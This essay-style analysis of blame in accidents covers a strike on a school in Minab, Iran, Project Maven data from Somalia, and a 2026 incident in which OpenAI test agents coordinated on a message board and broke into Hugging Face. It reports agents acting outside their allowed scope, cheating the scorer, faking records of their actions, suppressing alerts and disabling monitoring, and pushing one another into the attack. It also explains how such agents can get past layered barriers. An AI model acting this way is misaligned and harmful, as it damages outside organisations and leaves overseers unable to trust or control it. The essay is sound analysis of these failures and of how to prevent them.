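The officials' own list makes it harder to use the phrase as an excuse, because it includes decisions to demand an overwhelming assault, cut the civilian-harm team to one person, and leave it out of planning. These decisions shaped the conditions in which everyone else worked. On Elish's approach, the people who made them have more to answer for than an analyst who had minutes to look at a target. They could also foresee the general kind of harm, because the Pentagon had expanded its civilian-harm teams after a misidentification killed civilians in Kabul.

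Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, took this view in September, when he introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. It noted that the strike came after Hegseth had dismantled civilian-harm protections and removed senior military lawyers. The order of events doesn't prove these changes caused the strike, and the officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

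A rough calculation shows how much the staff cut could have slowed reviews. Suppose reviewing one target takes one person an hour and there are 1,000 targets. Working 40 hours a week, ten people would need two and a half weeks, while one person would need 25 weeks. If the list was settled only in the last few days, even the old team could not have reviewed all of it. But that team could have started earlier, or first reviewed the targets near homes and public buildings. Keeping the team out of planning may therefore have mattered as much as cutting its size.

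The leaders of 2026 can also say that they inherited the error. The school was separate from the base by 2017, and the analyst's note dates from 2019. The classification stayed wrong under three administrations, including the years when the civilian-harm teams were larger. Speed also had a military purpose, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

These are reasons to look at earlier officials too, but they don't clear the later ones. A commander who orders strikes on more than 1,000 targets in a day can expect some of the intelligence to be out of date. Even if only one entry in 500 is wrong, that is about two wrong targets in 1,000. A faster attack depends more on checks that staff made beforehand, so the order for speed was a reason to find out how good those checks were.

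We don't know whether anyone warned the people who set the pace. If they went ahead knowing that nobody was checking for old intelligence, the UN's phrase "beyond negligence" would describe their conduct well. If their staff had assured them that the list was up to date, more of the blame would fall on whoever gave that assurance. Bloomberg's sources have not disclosed this part of the inquiry.

"Humans, not AI" is a more convenient account for the people in charge. It puts the blame on what Albergotti describes as thousands of people who gather intelligence and study photographs. Nobody could discipline them all, and most of them presumably had nothing to do with the entry for Minab. It also leaves out the decisions about pace and staffing, which humans made too.

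Lawfare argues that the problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI. This is a useful correction to the public argument, which came days after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and quickly turned to whether Claude was to blame. But if software does in minutes what staff used to do in hours, it has changed the process. The work may have taken hours partly because people were reading the files. It would be worth finding out how often staff caught out-of-date entries in the older process.

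### An investigation nobody outside can read

The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026, and there was no public sign of a release by early December. The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told members of Congress he was committed to transparency. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

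Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources said that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was still going on.

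That answer could matter legally, because the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. If the Pentagon never declares the investigation complete, the 30 days never begin. The committee could also withhold the report from the public unless another law required publication. The Senate's draft has its own language to force the release of this report and others on civilian harm. In October, negotiators were still working on a common text.

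Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the government should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. An unpublished report might still help to fix them, since commanders can change their procedures without telling the public. But it does little for the families, who have no official explanation, and outsiders must judge the strike from what unnamed people chose to tell reporters.

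### Maven in Somalia

One strike can't show whether AI-assisted targeting usually puts civilians in more danger. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in wars, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Project Maven's computer vision reached an airbase there in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

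The results appeared in November 2026 in *Maven's dawn* and in Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which The Intercept published. The table's figures come secondhand from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
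|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths goes with the rise in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians:

153 × 25/64 ≈ 60

That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike.

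The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The proportions in the table are consistent with 9 of the earlier strikes and 31 of the later ones harming civilians. With those counts, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to dismiss as chance, but looser rules for strikes are a strong alternative explanation to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The designation loosened these requirements and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths.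 Maven was meant to help the military find more targets faster, so the same result would be expected under either explanation.

Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The Intercept acknowledges that without this information it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Its more modest claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound. The same data can't show that Maven increased harm, though a reader might easily infer that from the headline. In reply, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians, but the reported statement includes no figures to support this.

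Early Maven was also a different tool from the one staff used before the Minab strike. It looked for objects in video, and its first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, according to Manson. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on footage from there. In the Minab case, staff could find the building without help, but they needed to know what it was.

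A strike in Syria shows that even accurate detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from work, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and a person misjudged it as a threat.

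The commander at Barisha and the reviewers before Minab made their decisions themselves. Diplomats debating a treaty on autonomous weapons define such a weapon as a single system that both selects and strikes a target, so Maven would fall outside that definition. But a person who approves a strike without knowing that the intelligence is years old has little meaningful control over the strike.

It may be too late to measure Maven's effect by comparing strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. In March 2026, a spokesperson said the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Its use at Minab therefore doesn't by itself suggest that it caused the error, since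 nearly every strike that hit a real military target used it too. Investigators would have to compare strikes by how long people spent on each target and what they checked for themselves, which they can do only if the military kept those records.

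## Accidents caused by AI agents with no operator at the controls

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out its own steps towards a task, for example by running commands on a computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody approved the steps they took, whereas people approved the targets before the Minab strike, even if they had little time to check them. The joint-system view is based mostly on accidents with a pilot, driver or plant operator at the controls, so the break-in is a good test of whether the view still works without an operator.

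### The July break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems so it could decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into practice software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day.

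| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on a shared software service during training; some reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent doing this |
| 27 June | Used the message board during an ExploitGym test | Staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it stopped working | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing |
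| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems | After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests; it connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

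The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found them. But the agents believed the scorer would reject an answer found in the wrong way, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

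### The model's conduct as the fault

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence that something was wrong with the model. One agent described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but the agents went ahead. Wijk and colleagues found that other agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. The instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, so they hadn't simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

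A few agents refused to join the attack, and one of them called the activity on the board "clearly unethical." They worked in the same test environment as the others, so the environment didn't force an agent to attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so this figure doesn't measure how the model behaves in general.

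Starting with the model is also practical, because engineers are unlikely to find every flaw in the software around a model that is very good at finding flaws. A model that stops when a task proves impossible is safer even behind a weak barrier or when a customer deliberately gives it internet access. OpenAI is therefore changing its training to reward models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. It also wants to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks.

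However, OpenAI's training had helped to produce the conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by studying its outputs. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, and forbidden messages between agents, became more common during training that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says it has so many training tasks that it is difficult to make sure they all work as intended, but people at the company still chose what to reward. Such a tendency to cheat fits Reason's idea of a latent condition, because training builds it into the model and it does little harm until the model finds a way out of a test.

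### What people had set up

On the other reading, the agents could attack Hugging Face only because of decisions people had made. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later measured how often a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the same model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

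OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, since it can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to try. But this doesn't justify the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for misconduct, and it didn't use it on these tests, even though doing so would not have made the agents any less capable. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, so we can't tell whether the version it had in July would have done as well.

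The choice of tasks mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

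(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

Agents probably spent longer on tasks they couldn't finish, which gave them more time to find the board. Either way, giving them an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible would have removed much of the reason to cheat.

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents came together. But these events were connected. An agent with an impossible task was more likely to look for another way to pass, and that search could lead it to the board, where other agents offered help and encouragement. Multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

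OpenAI says that some staff had seen the message board in May and June, but that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about it. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

Outside companies played a smaller part. The shared service had flaws its supplier didn't know about, and Hugging Face's systems also had unknown flaws. Some of Hugging Face's users had left login details exposed online. All this made the break-in easier, but neither the supplier nor Hugging Face had any say in how OpenAI ran its test.

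Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Describing the evaluations as misconfigured attributes the breaches to the set-up. The set-up would explain most of what happened if the models had mistaken real organisations for practice targets, because they would have been doing the task they were given. If their reasoning showed that they knew the targets were real, their training would be at fault as well.

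### A component that looks for gaps

Safety engineers have always had to deal with components that have goals, because people are part of the systems they study. Kroll and colleagues advise analysts to assume in general that the people who run a system are acting in good faith to avoid failure. Analysts can't assume this about AI agents that are trying to fool a scorer. They also can't treat these agents like worn mechanical parts, because an agent can look for another way to fool the scorer after the first is blocked.

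Suppose, for illustration, that three independent barriers separate an agent from the internet, and each stops 99 attempts in 100. As with the hospital's three checks on prescriptions, a random fault gets past all three only once in a million attempts. But an agent that keeps its progress can work on one barrier at a time, so it needs about 100 attempts for each, or about 300 in total. If agents share what they learn, only one of them has to get past each barrier. OpenAI similarly concludes that agents can combine weaknesses that don't look dangerous when engineers assess them separately.

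Security engineers have long reasoned this way about burglars and hackers, but here the intruder was something OpenAI had built and placed inside its own system. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so they were likely to share its weaknesses, and adding more of them provided little independent checking.

The agents also changed one another's behaviour. One paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if somebody with authority had approved the attack. The first agent could have looked safe if tested alone. The joint-system view's argument against testing operator and machine separately therefore also applies to two machines.

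### Can a control structure include an agent?

Leveson's theory, STAMP, covers anything that pursues a goal and acts on feedback. An AI agent can be both a controller, like a driver, and part of the process that people are supposed to control. The table applies the four conditions for control that Dobbe lists.

| Condition | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass the test | Measure the models' abilities without harming anyone outside |
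| Action | Could run commands and, later, send messages to other agents | Could stop the test or cut its connections |
| Observation | Saw the results of their commands and other agents' messages | Received some security alerts, but did not monitor the agents' reasoning |
| Model | Wrongly assumed that the scorer checked their methods | Leaders did not know that the agents were communicating |

Both sides misunderstood the situation. The agents did so partly because OpenAI had told them in their instructions that they would fail if they used any other method. Had they known how the scorer worked, they could have submitted the answers they already had. OpenAI would still have had a cheating problem, but the break-in at Hugging Face might not have happened.

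This table is easy to draw up afterwards. Before the test, an analyst would probably have connected each agent to the shared service but not to the other agents, because the agents created that link themselves. She couldn't have listed everything an agent might do, but she could have written a constraint on the result, for example that no agent may exchange information with anything outside its own task. She would then have had reason to examine every service the agents shared. OpenAI could therefore have used STAMP to find the danger, provided somebody expected the agents to look for a way around the rules.

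Feedback is a harder problem, because the agents tried to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, all in small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors use, but that is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the researchers. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Sensors in a chemical plant can break, but the chemicals don't falsify the readings. Because agents can, their control structure needs at least one source of feedback that they can't alter.

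OpenAI also now says that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the June test continue, which they did because they saw no need to stop it. A pause within half an hour would have been soon enough in July, when the break-in took days. For faster attacks, OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns, which Bainbridge recommended for industrial failures that leave people no time to act.

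### Who has answered for it?

OpenAI said in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and acknowledged weaknesses in its response to early warnings. But it was addressing the public, which can't question its managers or penalize it.

Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them about an attack that copies of it took part in.

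As a result, the independent evidence mainly covers the agents' conduct, while most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB investigated both the operator and the company. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would also cover whether such misconduct began in training and whether a developer's remedies would work.

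Public authorities have begun to ask about OpenAI's part in the cyberattacks. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). A public-interest law organisation sued on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). California sued on 16 November, in what Reuters describes as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

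California's case rests almost entirely on the second reading. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices.

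No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying an NBC News report, says OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. To judge what OpenAI should have foreseen, we would need to know how many of the incidents happened before July and how serious they were. But its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, which gave them good reason to expect that agents might get out again, even without predicting the exact route to Hugging Face.

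OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This has some support, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. But the reply also helps California, because if every lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have prepared for it.

Another proposal is to hold the agent itself liable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to ships. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. The paper suggests that courts could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. One example is an agent that earns enough to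 pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an owner that was easy to find, OpenAI. It has already locked away the research model, which is close to arresting it, but this doesn't compensate anybody. If a court held such an agent liable in place of its owner, the agent could become a liability sink, taking on the legal responsibility with no money to pay the victims.
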